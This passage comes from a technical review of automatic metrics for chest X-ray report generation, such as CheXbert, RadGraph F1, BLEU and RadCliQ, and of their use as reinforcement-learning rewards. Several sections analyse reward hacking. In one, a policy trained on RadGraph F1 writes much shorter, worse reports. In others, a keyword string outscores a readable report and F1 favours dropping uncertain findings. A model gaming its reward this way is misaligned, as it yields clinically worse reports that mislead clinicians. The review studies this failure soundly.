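CheXbert similarity is a separate metric from CheXbert F1. Xu and colleagues describe it as the cosine similarity of the embeddings that CheXbert produces for the two reports. Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation*, instead describe it as a comparison of two vectors of 14 labels. They also use an earlier version of RadCliQ that includes only BLEU and RadGraph F1. Such differences make published values hard to reproduce.

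A fitted combination of scores can predict errors well on ordinary reports and still be a poor reward. Its coefficients reflect how the scores and the errors varied together in 200 reports, but a policy trained on it can raise whichever score is easiest to raise. For example, if BLEU and RadGraph F1 both had a coefficient of −1 (an invented value), a report that gained 0.3 on BLEU and lost 0.2 on RadGraph F1 would have 0.1 fewer predicted errors, although its findings would match the reference less well.

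Indirect evidence suggests that the wording component of RadCliQ, a two-part score, can dominate. Calamida and colleagues trained three models to predict RadCliQ and applied them to reports from the R2Gen generator. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 with BLEU-2 but only 0.15 to 0.25 with RadGraph F1. On reports from a second generator, the correlations with RadGraph F1 were 0.60 to 0.86, so the imbalance depends on the reports. In *ReFINE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise RadCliQ for relying on a small set of expensive human ratings.

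### How accurate the extractors are

The CheXbert and RadGraph papers both tested their extractors on reports from a hospital that had supplied no training data. CheXbert was trained on Stanford reports and tested on Boston reports, while RadGraph's extractor was trained on Boston reports and tested on Stanford reports. The last column of the table gives the F1 of one radiologist's annotations against another's on the same outside reports.

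| Extractor | Task | F1, training hospital | F1, other hospital | Radiologist, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 14 labels | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| RadGraph | entities | 0.940 | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| RadGraph | relations | 0.823 | 0.725 | 0.745 |

Accuracy was lower at the other hospital on all three tasks. The drop for CheXbert is probably overstated, because Smit and colleagues chose the best version of the model using the Stanford reports in the comparison. Much of the remaining error seems to come from ambiguous reports or annotation rules, since the radiologists also disagreed with each other. On the Stanford relations, for example, the two radiologists agreed with each other little better than the extractor agreed with them. Even an extractor close to human agreement gives a noisy reward when humans often disagree.

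The averages hide large differences between findings. On the Boston reports, CheXbert's F1 was 0.940 for atelectasis, 0.928 for pneumothorax and 0.919 for pleural effusion, but only 0.664 for "lung lesion", the label for nodules and masses, and 0.534 for "pleural other". A reward based on CheXbert is therefore least reliable for some of the findings that imitation training already tends to give little weight to.

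Some errors also depend on wording. Jain and colleagues found that RadGraph's extractor made mistakes on rarer terms, such as "fat pad", and a policy could learn to avoid these terms. Both tests used reports written by radiologists, so they do not show how accurate the extractors are on text from a policy whose style has changed during training.

There is less evidence from elsewhere. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* mentions that CheXbert's performance varied on the study's own dataset, CXR-27, so the system's developers built another labeller. They report scores from both.

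Other kinds of scan pose a larger problem because all the reports Jain and colleagues annotated describe chest X-rays, although they designed their annotation rules for radiology reports in general. *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies* (2022) nevertheless used RadGraph to build an evaluation score for work that covers other body parts and scan types. RadGraph-XL, a later dataset, adds annotated CT and MRI reports. RaTEScore's extractor was trained from the start on sentences covering nine types of scan.

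### What the scores miss

A label score cannot identify a finding that has no label. One of the false reports in the BERTScore comparison invented free air under the diaphragm, which none of CheXbert's 12 abnormality labels covers. This error would turn a correct "no finding" label blank, but the score could not distinguish free air from any other unlisted abnormality. By comparison, Jain and colleagues mention PadChest, a chest X-ray collection with labels for 174 findings. Xu and colleagues describe a newer labeller, SRR-BERT, whose 55 labels reduce the problem but do not remove it.

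The usual F1 counts only positive labels, so it treats a finding that a report rules out the same as one it doesn't mention. In the 190,460 Stanford reports, the rule-based labeller marked pneumothorax as positive in 9%, negative in 25% and blank in 64%. A program scores no higher for explicitly ruling out a pneumothorax than for not mentioning it, even when the X-ray was taken to check for one. It is also unclear whether a blank in the reference means that the finding was absent.

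Developers also have to decide how to count uncertain labels. The same labeller marked pneumonia as positive in 4,647 reports and as uncertain in 15,907. If a developer counts uncertain mentions as positive, the number of pneumonia cases more than quadruples, and "possible pneumonia" earns the same credit as "definite pneumonia". If the developer counts them as negative, most mentions of possible or actual pneumonia are dropped from the target. RadGraph has a separate type for uncertain observations, but its extractor identified them with an F1 of only about 0.7 at both hospitals. None of RaTEScore's five types is for uncertain observations.

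CheXbert ignores side and severity. RadGraph F1 includes them, but that may not be enough to catch such errors in practice. Xu and colleagues asked radiologists to count errors in three generated reports for each of 208 studies, then tested whether higher-scoring reports for the same patient had fewer errors. CheXbert did well on clinically significant omissions, with a correlation of −0.50 (higher scores went with fewer omissions). For wrong locations and wrong severity, the three best scores were all wording scores, and even they did not correlate significantly with the number of errors. Only 35 to 80 studies were usable for each of these comparisons, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

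Labels also don't record change over time, so a pleural effusion gets the same label whether it is growing or shrinking. *RadGraph2* (2023) extends RadGraph's annotations to disease progression.

Neither CheXbert F1 nor RadGraph F1 weights errors by clinical importance. In the Stanford reports, three labels (support devices, lung opacity and pleural effusion) account for 61% of all positive labels, and support devices have six times as many as pneumothorax. Micro F1 therefore depends far more on whether a program mentions tubes and pacemakers than on whether it finds a collapsed lung. Macro F1 gives the two labels equal weight, which is still hard to defend clinically. RadGraph F1 gives equal weight to words, so missing "small" can lower the score as much as missing "pneumothorax". It also does not check grammar, and Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a policy trained on it alone could learn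 to write strings of keywords.

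## How well the scores agree with radiologists

Developers test whether a proxy score agrees with radiologists by asking radiologists to count the errors in a set of reports, then checking whether reports with better scores have fewer errors. Many have used the same set, the 200 chest X-ray reports of ReXVal.

### ReXVal

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, drew 50 studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set. For each study, they took four candidate reports from the training set, one closest to the reference report on each of BLEU-2, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. Each candidate was a real report that a radiologist had written for another study. The team used only the impression, the short summary at the end of a report.

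Six board-certified radiologists, who did not know where the candidates came from, compared them with the reference and counted errors in six categories:

- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a finding in the wrong location or position
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

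They counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, so each radiologist gave every report 12 numbers.

The dataset's creators measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares reports two at a time. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the report with the better score also has fewer errors, and D is the number in which it has more. A τ of 0 is what coin tosses would give, and a τ of 0.5 means that the score orders three pairs out of four correctly. (They used a variant that adjusts for ties.)

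| Score | τ with all errors | τ with significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

All four scores agree moderately with the radiologists, and the two wording scores do about as well as the two clinical ones. The differences are probably too small to rank them, since τ has a standard error of roughly 0.05 with 200 independent reports. Calamida and colleagues and *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* later ranked RadGraph F1 first among the single scores, but *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) gave both RadGraph F1 and BERTScore a τ of about 0.51 to 0.53.

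The first version of RadCliQ reached 0.522, but this is not an independent test, because its designers had fitted it to the same reports.

The choice of candidate reports limits what any of these figures can show. Yu and colleagues wanted reports close enough to the reference for radiologists to pinpoint each error, and they caution that the set may not represent reports that differ more. Reports chosen for their BLEU scores averaged 0.566, while the best of five trained models tested at the time reached 0.087. ReXVal also contains only text written by radiologists, so it lacks the odd phrasing and repetition that a model might produce.

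The results may not carry over to weaker reports. The same group compared the five trained models with a baseline that gave each patient a random report from the training set. BLEU and RadGraph F1 ranked all five models above the baseline, but BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not, even though BERTScore had the highest τ. But no radiologist rated these reports, so some of the models may really have been no better than the baseline.

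### Disagreement among the radiologists

In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated how closely the six radiologists agreed with each other. The table shows their results averaged over the four sets of 50 candidates. Each number is the mean correlation between two radiologists' error counts.

| Error category | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.47 | 0.20 |
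| Omission | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Wrong location | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Wrong severity | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Comparison not in the reference | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Omitted comparison | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these ratings is not enough to show that a score is clinically reliable. This seems right for individual categories, especially insignificant errors, on which two radiologists barely agreed. The objection is weaker when a developer averages the ratings of all six radiologists, because much of their disagreement cancels out. If six raters' counts correlate at 0.43, their average has a reliability of 6 × 0.43 / (1 + 5 × 0.43), or about 0.82, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Noise in the ratings therefore probably explains only part of the gap between a τ of 0.5 and perfect agreement.

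Their other criticisms are harder to answer. The six categories do not cover wrong measurements, wrongly expressed uncertainty or reports that contradict themselves, even though calling an 8 cm tumour a 4 cm one could change the treatment. The radiologists also did not record why they considered one error significant and another harmless, so developers cannot learn this from the data.

Several language-model judges, including GREEN, score reports using the six error categories from ReXVal. The comparison is therefore somewhat circular when their developers test them on ReXVal. These judges have an advantage there because they count the same kinds of error as the radiologists did and ignore the same others.

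### Tests with planted errors

Li and colleagues built an alternative test from reports with known changes. They had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite 50 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 20 from ReXVal, changing one aspect at a time. Clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. Half contain a significant error, such as a 3 cm mass changed to 8 cm. The other half contain a harmless change, such as "left retrocardiac opacity" rewritten as an opacity behind the heart on the left side.

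A good score would be low for the first half and high for the second half. The table gives averages on a scale of 0 to 100, and each of the last two columns covers ten significant errors. AlignScore is a general-purpose measure of whether one text supports another.

| Score | Harmless changes | Significant errors | Wrong location | Negation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 42 | 78 | 88 | 83 |
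| ROUGE-L | 66 | 88 | 94 | 89 |
| METEOR | 70 | 89 | 96 | 91 |
| BERTScore | 93 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| AlignScore | 63 | 72 | 51 | 79 |
| CheXbert F1 | 90 | 88 | 100 | 69 |
| RadGraph F1 | 59 | 81 | 90 | 89 |
| RaTEScore | 76 | 89 | 93 | 92 |
| GREEN | 75 | 74 | 67 | 81 |

Seven of the nine scores were higher on average for reports with significant errors than for reports with harmless changes, and the other two, CheXbert F1 and GREEN, hardly distinguished them. The test design exaggerates this result, because Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors and often cut it from the pairs with harmless changes. One wrong word in a 40-word report leaves 39 words that match, while rewording a five-word fragment may leave none. The low scores for harmless changes are therefore partly due to the length of the texts.

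Comparisons within a column are safer. Of the nine scores, CheXbert F1 was the best at penalising negation errors and the worst at penalising wrong locations. Its labels do not record location, and its penalty for those errors rounded to zero.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues rewrote four reports at five levels of error severity. Every score went up when a single significant error replaced minor factual slips, and again when a self-contradiction replaced several significant errors. They attribute this to the amount of text changed, since the more serious error in each case involved a smaller edit. With only four reports per level, the result is suggestive at best.

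*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a score depends on writing style. The researchers collected 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then added a few errors to a copy of the rewrite. The researchers scored this flawed copy against both the hospital's original and the error-free rewrite. The errors are the same in both comparisons, so a score that measures only content should not change.

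The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the number of errors physicians counted, given as an average over the six hospitals and a range. A positive correlation means the score agreed with the physicians.

| Score | Average, original style | Average, matching style | Correlation, original style | Correlation, matching style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
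| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.86 | −0.28 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.07 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.65 | 0.79 | −0.06 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.42 | 0.68 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| FineRadScore (faulty lines, lower is better) | 4.29 | 4.05 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

Matching the style more than tripled BLEU-2, even though the planted errors stayed the same. RadGraph F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.68, so a score based on extracted findings can also depend heavily on style. Style also affected two versions of RadCliQ. Only FineRadScore, for which GPT-4 read the reports line by line, showed no significant difference at any hospital.

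BLEU-2 correlated negatively with the physicians' judgement at all six hospitals, so reports with more errors tended to have higher BLEU. Length may be part of the reason, because a long report has room for more errors but also has more unchanged text that can match. Banerjee and colleagues give an opposite example, where the original report was a single sentence about bronchitis. The generated report had one error but also said which problems the patient did not have, and its BLEU-2 was 0.09.

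In another example from Banerjee and colleagues, the original report rules out consolidation and pneumonia, while the generated one asserts both and concludes that there are acute changes. RadGraph F1 was low, at 0.35, and they treat this as a failure of the score because the reviewer had counted only one error. But a false diagnosis of pneumonia can lead to unnecessary treatment, so the low score arguably reflected the seriousness of the mistake better than the error count did.

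The physicians' ratings are fairly weak evidence. The two reviewers were an internist and a radiology resident, and normally only one of them reviewed each report. With 40 reports per hospital, a correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3 could easily be due to chance. FineRadScore may also have had an advantage, because GPT-4 both inserted the errors and checked for them. The evidence that style affects the scores does not depend on the physicians' ratings and is much stronger.

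### Ratings of reports written by models

Xu and colleagues collected error counts for 208 studies. Three trained models (CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and the CheXpert-Plus model) generated the candidate reports, so the dataset avoids the main weakness of ReXVal. The counts cover the findings section as well as the impression, and include a seventh category for clumsy or ungrammatical writing.

Agreement was much weaker than on ReXVal. Across all 624 candidates, GREEN's scores had the strongest agreement with the number of significant errors (τ = −0.183), followed by RadCliQ's (−0.107). Negative values mean agreement because higher scores should go with fewer errors. BERTScore, ROUGE, RadGraph F1 and BLEU had no significant correlation with the number of errors, and higher CheXbert scores went with slightly more errors (0.074).

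These figures mix easy and difficult patients, and a patient with many abnormalities gives any model more chances to make mistakes. Comparing only reports on the same patient avoids this problem and is closer to what GRPO does. GREEN again did best (τ = −0.195), followed closely by BERTScore (−0.160) and BLEU (−0.153), and all three results were significant. Ignoring ties, these values mean that GREEN gives the better of two reports the higher score about 60% of the time, and BLEU about 58%.

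The results by category are more worrying. No score had a statistically significant correlation with the number of significant false findings, and the strongest correlation, GREEN's, was only −0.082. RadCliQ and BERTScore did correlate with clumsy writing, at −0.350 and −0.251. On these reports, BERTScore therefore tracked clumsy writing more clearly than false findings. The writing category had only 35 usable studies, so the exact size of its correlations is uncertain.

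Other groups have collected smaller sets of ratings. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* follows the ReXVal method for 100 IU-Xray studies, with two radiologists and eight error categories.

A larger study, which had no error counts from radiologists, found that two scores with similar results on ReXVal can disagree. Alzughaibi used the model RadVLM to generate reports for 3,000 chest X-rays, then compared the BERTScore of each impression with the RadGraph F1 of the findings section. An increase of one standard deviation in BERTScore went with an increase of only about 0.03 in RadGraph F1. The link may be weak partly because the scores covered different sections, but a developer still could not use the wording of the impression to judge whether the findings behind it were right.

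### Reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians judge the generated reports directly, and the results can look much better than the scores suggest. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviews 101 studies, including an evaluation of the model Flamingo-CXR. Readers judged its reports equivalent or preferable to the clinicians' reports in 233 of 300 cases (77.7%) from one dataset and 170 of 303 (56.1%) from another, so neither figure should be quoted alone. Both figures also combine ties with wins. A reader can prefer a report that still contains a serious error, and clinically significant errors persisted in this study.

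Another chest X-ray study in the review collected 8,580 ratings for each kind of report. Readers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. A program that reproduced the radiologists' reports exactly would get a perfect BLEU or RadGraph F1 score, even though readers rejected more than a quarter of those reports.

Huang and colleagues judged 86 of the 101 studies to be at high or serious risk of bias and none to be at low risk. Acceptance and preference are also coarse measures because they don't show which findings were wrong. Some developers calculate finding scores and also ask radiologists to rate the reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* includes both, with five radiologists rating 300 cases without being told which reports came from the model.

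### When a model searches for high scores

All the correlations above describe a fixed set of reports that nobody wrote to raise the score in question. A policy trained on that score writes new reports containing more of whatever raises the score, including features that were too rare in the original reports to affect the correlation.

Suppose one sentence appears in 1% of the reports in a rating set. It raises the score by three standard deviations but makes the report one standard deviation worse, and the score is otherwise perfect. The correlation between score and quality over the whole set is still about 0.93. A policy that learns to put the sentence in every report will gain almost three standard deviations in score and lose one in quality. (The numbers are invented.)

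ReXVal gives a small real example, because its creators chose the candidate reports by searching for high scores. BLEU and RadGraph F1 correlated almost equally with the total number of errors (τ = 0.459 and 0.463). But the reports with the highest BLEU averaged 0.61 significant false findings, compared with 0.30 for those with the highest RadGraph F1. Reports picked by CheXbert similarity averaged 0.19 significant location errors, compared with 0.09 for those picked by BLEU. The search could only return reports that radiologists had already written, whereas a policy can compose new ones and so has many more ways to exploit a score's weaknesses.

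A weak correlation doesn't prove that a score will be a bad reward, either. BLEU scored the better of two reports for the same patient higher only slightly more often than chance, but training repeats such comparisons over thousands of images, so even a small tendency to favour better reports can add up. As with extraction errors, the outcome depends on whether the score's mistakes are random or systematic. Developers can't determine this from a correlation, so they have to train a model on the score and check its reports by other means.

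## Reinforcement learning on wording and finding scores

Between 2018 and 2022, developers moved towards using finding scores as rewards. These scores come closer than wording scores to what a clinician cares about, but two later papers that trained the same model on different rewards got better results from wording scores than from RadGraph F1, a finding score.

### From CIDEr to RadGraph

An early system, from *Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Reinforced Agent for Medical Image Report Generation* (2018), built each report one sentence at a time, either retrieving a template or writing a new sentence. Its developers chose CIDEr as the reward because it had done better than BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE in image captioning. Each sentence earned the amount by which it raised the score of the report so far:

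reward of sentence i = CIDEr(sentences 1 to i) − CIDEr(sentences 1 to i − 1)

This is more precise than GRPO, which gives every token in a report the same advantage, but the reward still measures only wording. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) kept CIDEr for readability and added a second reward for correct CheXpert labels. The second reward was meant to fix the poor clinical accuracy of models trained on CIDEr alone.

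Labels cover only 14 conditions. To reward completeness, Miura, Zhang and colleagues used general biomedical software to pick out all the medical terms in the generated and reference reports (*Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, 2020). Their first reward, fact_ENT, is the F1 score between the two sets of terms. In their example, the reports share only "pleural" and "effusion" and score 33.3 out of 100.

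The first reward ignores negation, so "no pleural effusion" matches "small pleural effusion" on both "pleural" and "effusion". The second reward, fact_ENTNLI, addresses this by finding the sentence in the reference report most similar to the generated one and using a language model to check whether the two contradict each other. If they do, the shared terms don't count.

Delbrouck and colleagues wanted to replace the general-purpose software with RadGraph, which is specific to chest X-rays and can penalise a contradiction without a separate model. They trained with self-critical sequence training, an older method than GRPO, in which the update for a sampled report is proportional to

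(reward of the report − baseline) × gradient of the report's log-probability

The baseline estimates the model's average reward. Delbrouck and colleagues tested all three versions of RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR and compared them with the earlier rewards. All scores are out of 100, and CheXbert F1 covers five labels.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CheXbert F1 | fact_ENT | fact_ENTNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miura's model, imitation only | 11.5 | 44.7 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
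| + fact_ENT | 11.1 | 56.7 | 39.5 | 34.8 |
| + fact_ENTNLI | 11.4 | 56.7 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
| Delbrouck's model, imitation only | 10.5 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 26.8 |
| + RadGraph, entities | 11.4 | 59.4 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| + RadGraph, partial | 11.4 | 62.2 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| + RadGraph, complete | 11.6 | 51.4 | 41.8 | 40.9 |

The finding rewards raised all the finding scores substantially but barely changed BLEU-4. The partial version did better than the complete one, which rewards a relation only if both its type and its target are correct. Only 20.4% of the relations the model wrote under the complete version met this standard, so about four in five received no reward, even if they were partly correct.

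But Delbrouck and colleagues never used the RadGraph rewards alone. To stop the model from writing strings of keywords, they weighted RadGraph F1 at 0.495, BERTScore at 0.495 and the imitation loss at 0.01. The table has no row for BERTScore alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RadGraph. The differences between the three versions are easier to interpret, because BERTScore had the same weight in each.

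The partial version also had side effects. The model named 20% more anatomical terms than the reference reports did, and it stopped expressing uncertainty. Its recall for uncertain observations fell from 3% to zero, and about 30% of the words that the references marked as uncertain appeared as definitely present or absent.

Two radiologists compared the RadGraph model's reports with those of the fact_ENTNLI model on up to 100 studies, using a scale from −2 to 2. Both preferred the RadGraph model on average, by 0.49 and 0.89 points. This is evidence that one finding reward can improve on another, but the radiologists didn't rate a model trained on a wording score.

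A year later, *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) based its reward on similarity measured with CXR-BERT, a language model for chest X-ray reports, rather than on extracted findings. The paper also proposed this similarity as an evaluation score, although it can't serve as a held-out score for a model trained with it as the reward.

### Four rewards for the same model

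Gundersen and colleagues ran the most informative comparison in December 2025. They started from RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained by imitation on chest X-rays, and trained four copies with GRPO, each on a different reward:

- RadCliQ, with its sign reversed
- BERTScore
- the complete version of RadGraph F1
- GLEU, a wording score related to BLEU

GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower value. The standard training run had 300 steps of 512 images each. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR. GREEN, a language-model judge, is not part of any of the four rewards.

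| Reward | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 26.0 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 29.0 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
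| RadGraph F1 (complete) | 22.8 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph F1 more than halved the length of the reports and worsened every other score. RadGraph F1 itself rose by only 1.1 points, less than under any other reward. Gundersen and colleagues call this strong evidence of reward hacking.

The small rise of 1.1 points in RadGraph F1 is partly misleading, because training used the complete version of the metric and evaluation used the partial one. The reward itself may have risen much more. The result is still poor, since the reports got worse on CheXbert F1 and GREEN, but the table can't show how successfully the policy exploited its reward.

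The other three rewards improved every score. RadCliQ was best on four of the seven, but this is less impressive because RadCliQ is itself one of the seven and includes two of the others, BERTScore and RadGraph F1. More surprisingly, training on GLEU, which contains no clinical information, raised CheXbert micro F1 by 7 points, RadGraph F1 by 6.3 and GREEN by 4.6. Macro F1 also rose, so the benefit was probably not limited to common findings.

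Gundersen and colleagues caution that GREEN tends to give longer reports higher scores, which may explain why the GLEU and BERTScore rewards led to higher GREEN scores than the RadCliQ reward. They give one result per reward, with no confidence intervals, so differences of a point or less between the three successful rewards may not be meaningful.

### How a short report can earn more

F1 is supposed to discourage short reports because leaving out findings lowers recall. But it also charges for every wrong statement, and sometimes the second effect is larger. If a report makes g statements, the reference makes r and m of them match, then

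F1 = 2m / (g + r)

Adding a statement that has probability p of matching adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises the expected score only if p is greater than half the current F1, so a policy can gain by leaving out any statement with a lower chance of matching.

Stricter matching can push many statements below this threshold. Suppose the reference makes 16 statements. The policy can write a full report of 16 statements, or only the four safest, such as "no pneumothorax", which each have an 80% chance of matching. The other 12 describe abnormalities and their location, and have a 25% chance of matching under a lenient rule but only 10% under a strict one. (These numbers are invented.)

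| Score | Full report | Four safest statements |
|---|---|---|
| F1, lenient matching | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| F1, strict matching | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Lower of precision and recall, strict matching | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Under strict matching, the short report gets a higher F1, even though it omits most of what is wrong with the patient. The complete version of RadGraph F1 is strict in this way, because one wrong anatomical term can lose a report the credit for every entity that points to it. This would explain both the shorter reports and the fall in CheXbert F1, which counts only positive findings.

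The last row of the table uses the same rule as GLEU, which takes the lower of precision and recall. This is the same as dividing m by the larger of g and r. As long as the report is shorter than the reference, an extra statement doesn't change the denominator, so leaving it out never raises the score. This fits the experiment, where reports from the model trained on GLEU stayed at about 209 characters. BLEU's brevity penalty has a similar purpose.

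The training algorithm may also have contributed. The GRPO formula that Gundersen and colleagues used averages over the tokens of each report separately, which gives each token in a short report more weight. But they used the same formula for all four rewards, and only RadGraph F1 led to a collapse in length.

The experiment is therefore evidence against using the complete version of RadGraph F1 as the only reward, but weaker evidence against finding scores in general. In the 2022 experiments, the complete version improved the reports when combined with BERTScore, and the partial version brought them closer to the length of the references. The median report was 25% shorter than the reference after imitation and 7% shorter after training on the partial version.

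### BLEU-4 as a reward

Guo, Tahir and Wang argued in *REVA-PO* (July 2026) that BLEU-4 is a better reward than CheXpert F1 or RadGraph F1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it a list of likely diseases from a separate image classifier. They then trained it with a modified form of GRPO on 10,000 MIMIC-CXR examples, sampling four reports per image.

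Their case against RadGraph F1 begins with two candidate reports for a normal chest. The metric gives 0.500 to a readable, correct report and 0.750 to one that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no". BLEU ranks the readable report higher, at 0.167 to 0.029.

The example works because RadGraph F1 doesn't penalise bad grammar or count synonyms as matches. The readable report uses "cardiac silhouette" and "osseous" where the reference has "heart size" and "bony", while the nonsensical one repeats the reference's words.

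This shows that the reward is misspecified, but the policy that Guo and colleagues trained on RadGraph F1 didn't end up writing strings of keywords. Its BLEU-4 rose slightly, which would be almost impossible if it had. The table compares this policy with the one trained on BLEU-4.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CheXpert precision | CheXpert recall | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
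| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.281 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.293 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |

Using RadGraph F1 as the reward had little effect here, good or bad. Using BLEU-4 as the reward improved all five scores and also raised RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246.

However, the comparison may favour BLEU-4. The method periodically restarts training from the version of the policy with the best validation score. This score is the average of six wording scores and 0.1 times RadGraph F1. At the final model's scores, RadGraph F1 contributes less than 2% of the total. If Guo and colleagues used the same rule for every reward, they repeatedly returned the RadGraph policy to the version with the best wording scores.

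CheXpert F1 did worst as a reward, and training on it consistently collapsed early. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its high variance, since the four reports on an image often had very different scores. High variance can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so a larger spread does not by itself produce larger updates.

Large jumps in the score are a more likely cause. If the reference has one positive label, a report with only that label scores 1, a report that adds a false label scores 0.67, and a report that misses it scores 0. One phrase can therefore determine the advantage of every other word in the report. The 2019 system also used a label reward, but combined it with CIDEr, which may have made training more stable.

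### Whether BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agree

To explain why BLEU-4 works, Guo and colleagues measured how often it pushes the policy in the same direction as CheXpert F1 would. They sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation images and calculated each report's advantage under both rewards. If the two advantages have the same sign, both rewards would change the report's probability in the same direction. They also checked how often the same report scored highest of the four under both rewards.

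| Measure | Before training | After training on BLEU-4 | Expected if the scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign | 0.756 | 0.805 | about 0.5 |
| Same best report | 0.619 | 0.782 | 0.25 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes no ties and, for the signs, about as many reports above the group's average as below it. The figures before training are more useful because they describe the reports the policy starts from. They suggest that BLEU-4 pushes about three in four reports in the same direction as CheXpert F1 would.

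Ties make both measures hard to interpret. CheXpert F1 often gives several reports the same score because they have the same labels. If all four reports tie, their CheXpert F1 advantages are zero (or undefined, depending on the code), and the published formula counts this as disagreement with any nonzero BLEU-4 advantage. The paper gives no separate rule for ties, so 0.756 could understate the real agreement.

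Identical reports cause the opposite error. If the policy writes the same report four times, each reward scores all four copies equally, but the formula still counts four agreements. Reinforcement learning often makes a policy's samples more alike, so agreement could rise for this reason alone. If a fifth of the groups consisted of identical reports after training and nothing else changed, the first measure would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.756, or 0.805, which is the value Guo and colleagues found.

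Ties probably don't fully explain the rise. The same assumption would raise the second measure only to about 0.70, well below 0.782, and CheXpert F1 still varied considerably within groups after training. But without a count of the ties, the rise is only weak evidence that BLEU-4 and clinical accuracy became more closely linked.

Even a real rise in agreement would be limited evidence, because the later figures describe only reports from a policy trained on BLEU-4. Such a policy may word each finding the way the references most often do, so that a report with the right label also has the right words. The measure can't detect mistakes that affect neither score. It also compares reports only with others on the same image, so agreement could rise even if all of them got worse.

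Guo and colleagues thank a radiologist for help with evaluation, but their argument for BLEU-4 relies on automatic scores. They also show two cases where the final model corrected earlier mistakes. In one, it correctly moved a lung abnormality from the left side to the right. In the other, it changed a "moderate" enlargement of the heart to a "mild" one and removed several false findings. CheXpert labels don't record side or severity, so these improvements would be valuable if they were common, but two selected cases can't show that they are.

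### Why a weak metric can work as a reward

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that BLEU is a poor measure of clinical quality. Several explanations are possible, and they could all be true.

Guo and colleagues emphasise that BLEU-4 gives a denser signal. It changes with almost every phrase, so it can usually rank four similar reports, while a label score often can't. The 2022 results partly support this, since the partial version of RadGraph F1, which gives credit more often, was a better reward than the complete one. But Guo and colleagues overstate the point when they call BLEU-4 token-level supervision, because GRPO still reduces it to one number per report. A dense reward also doesn't help if it favours worse reports.

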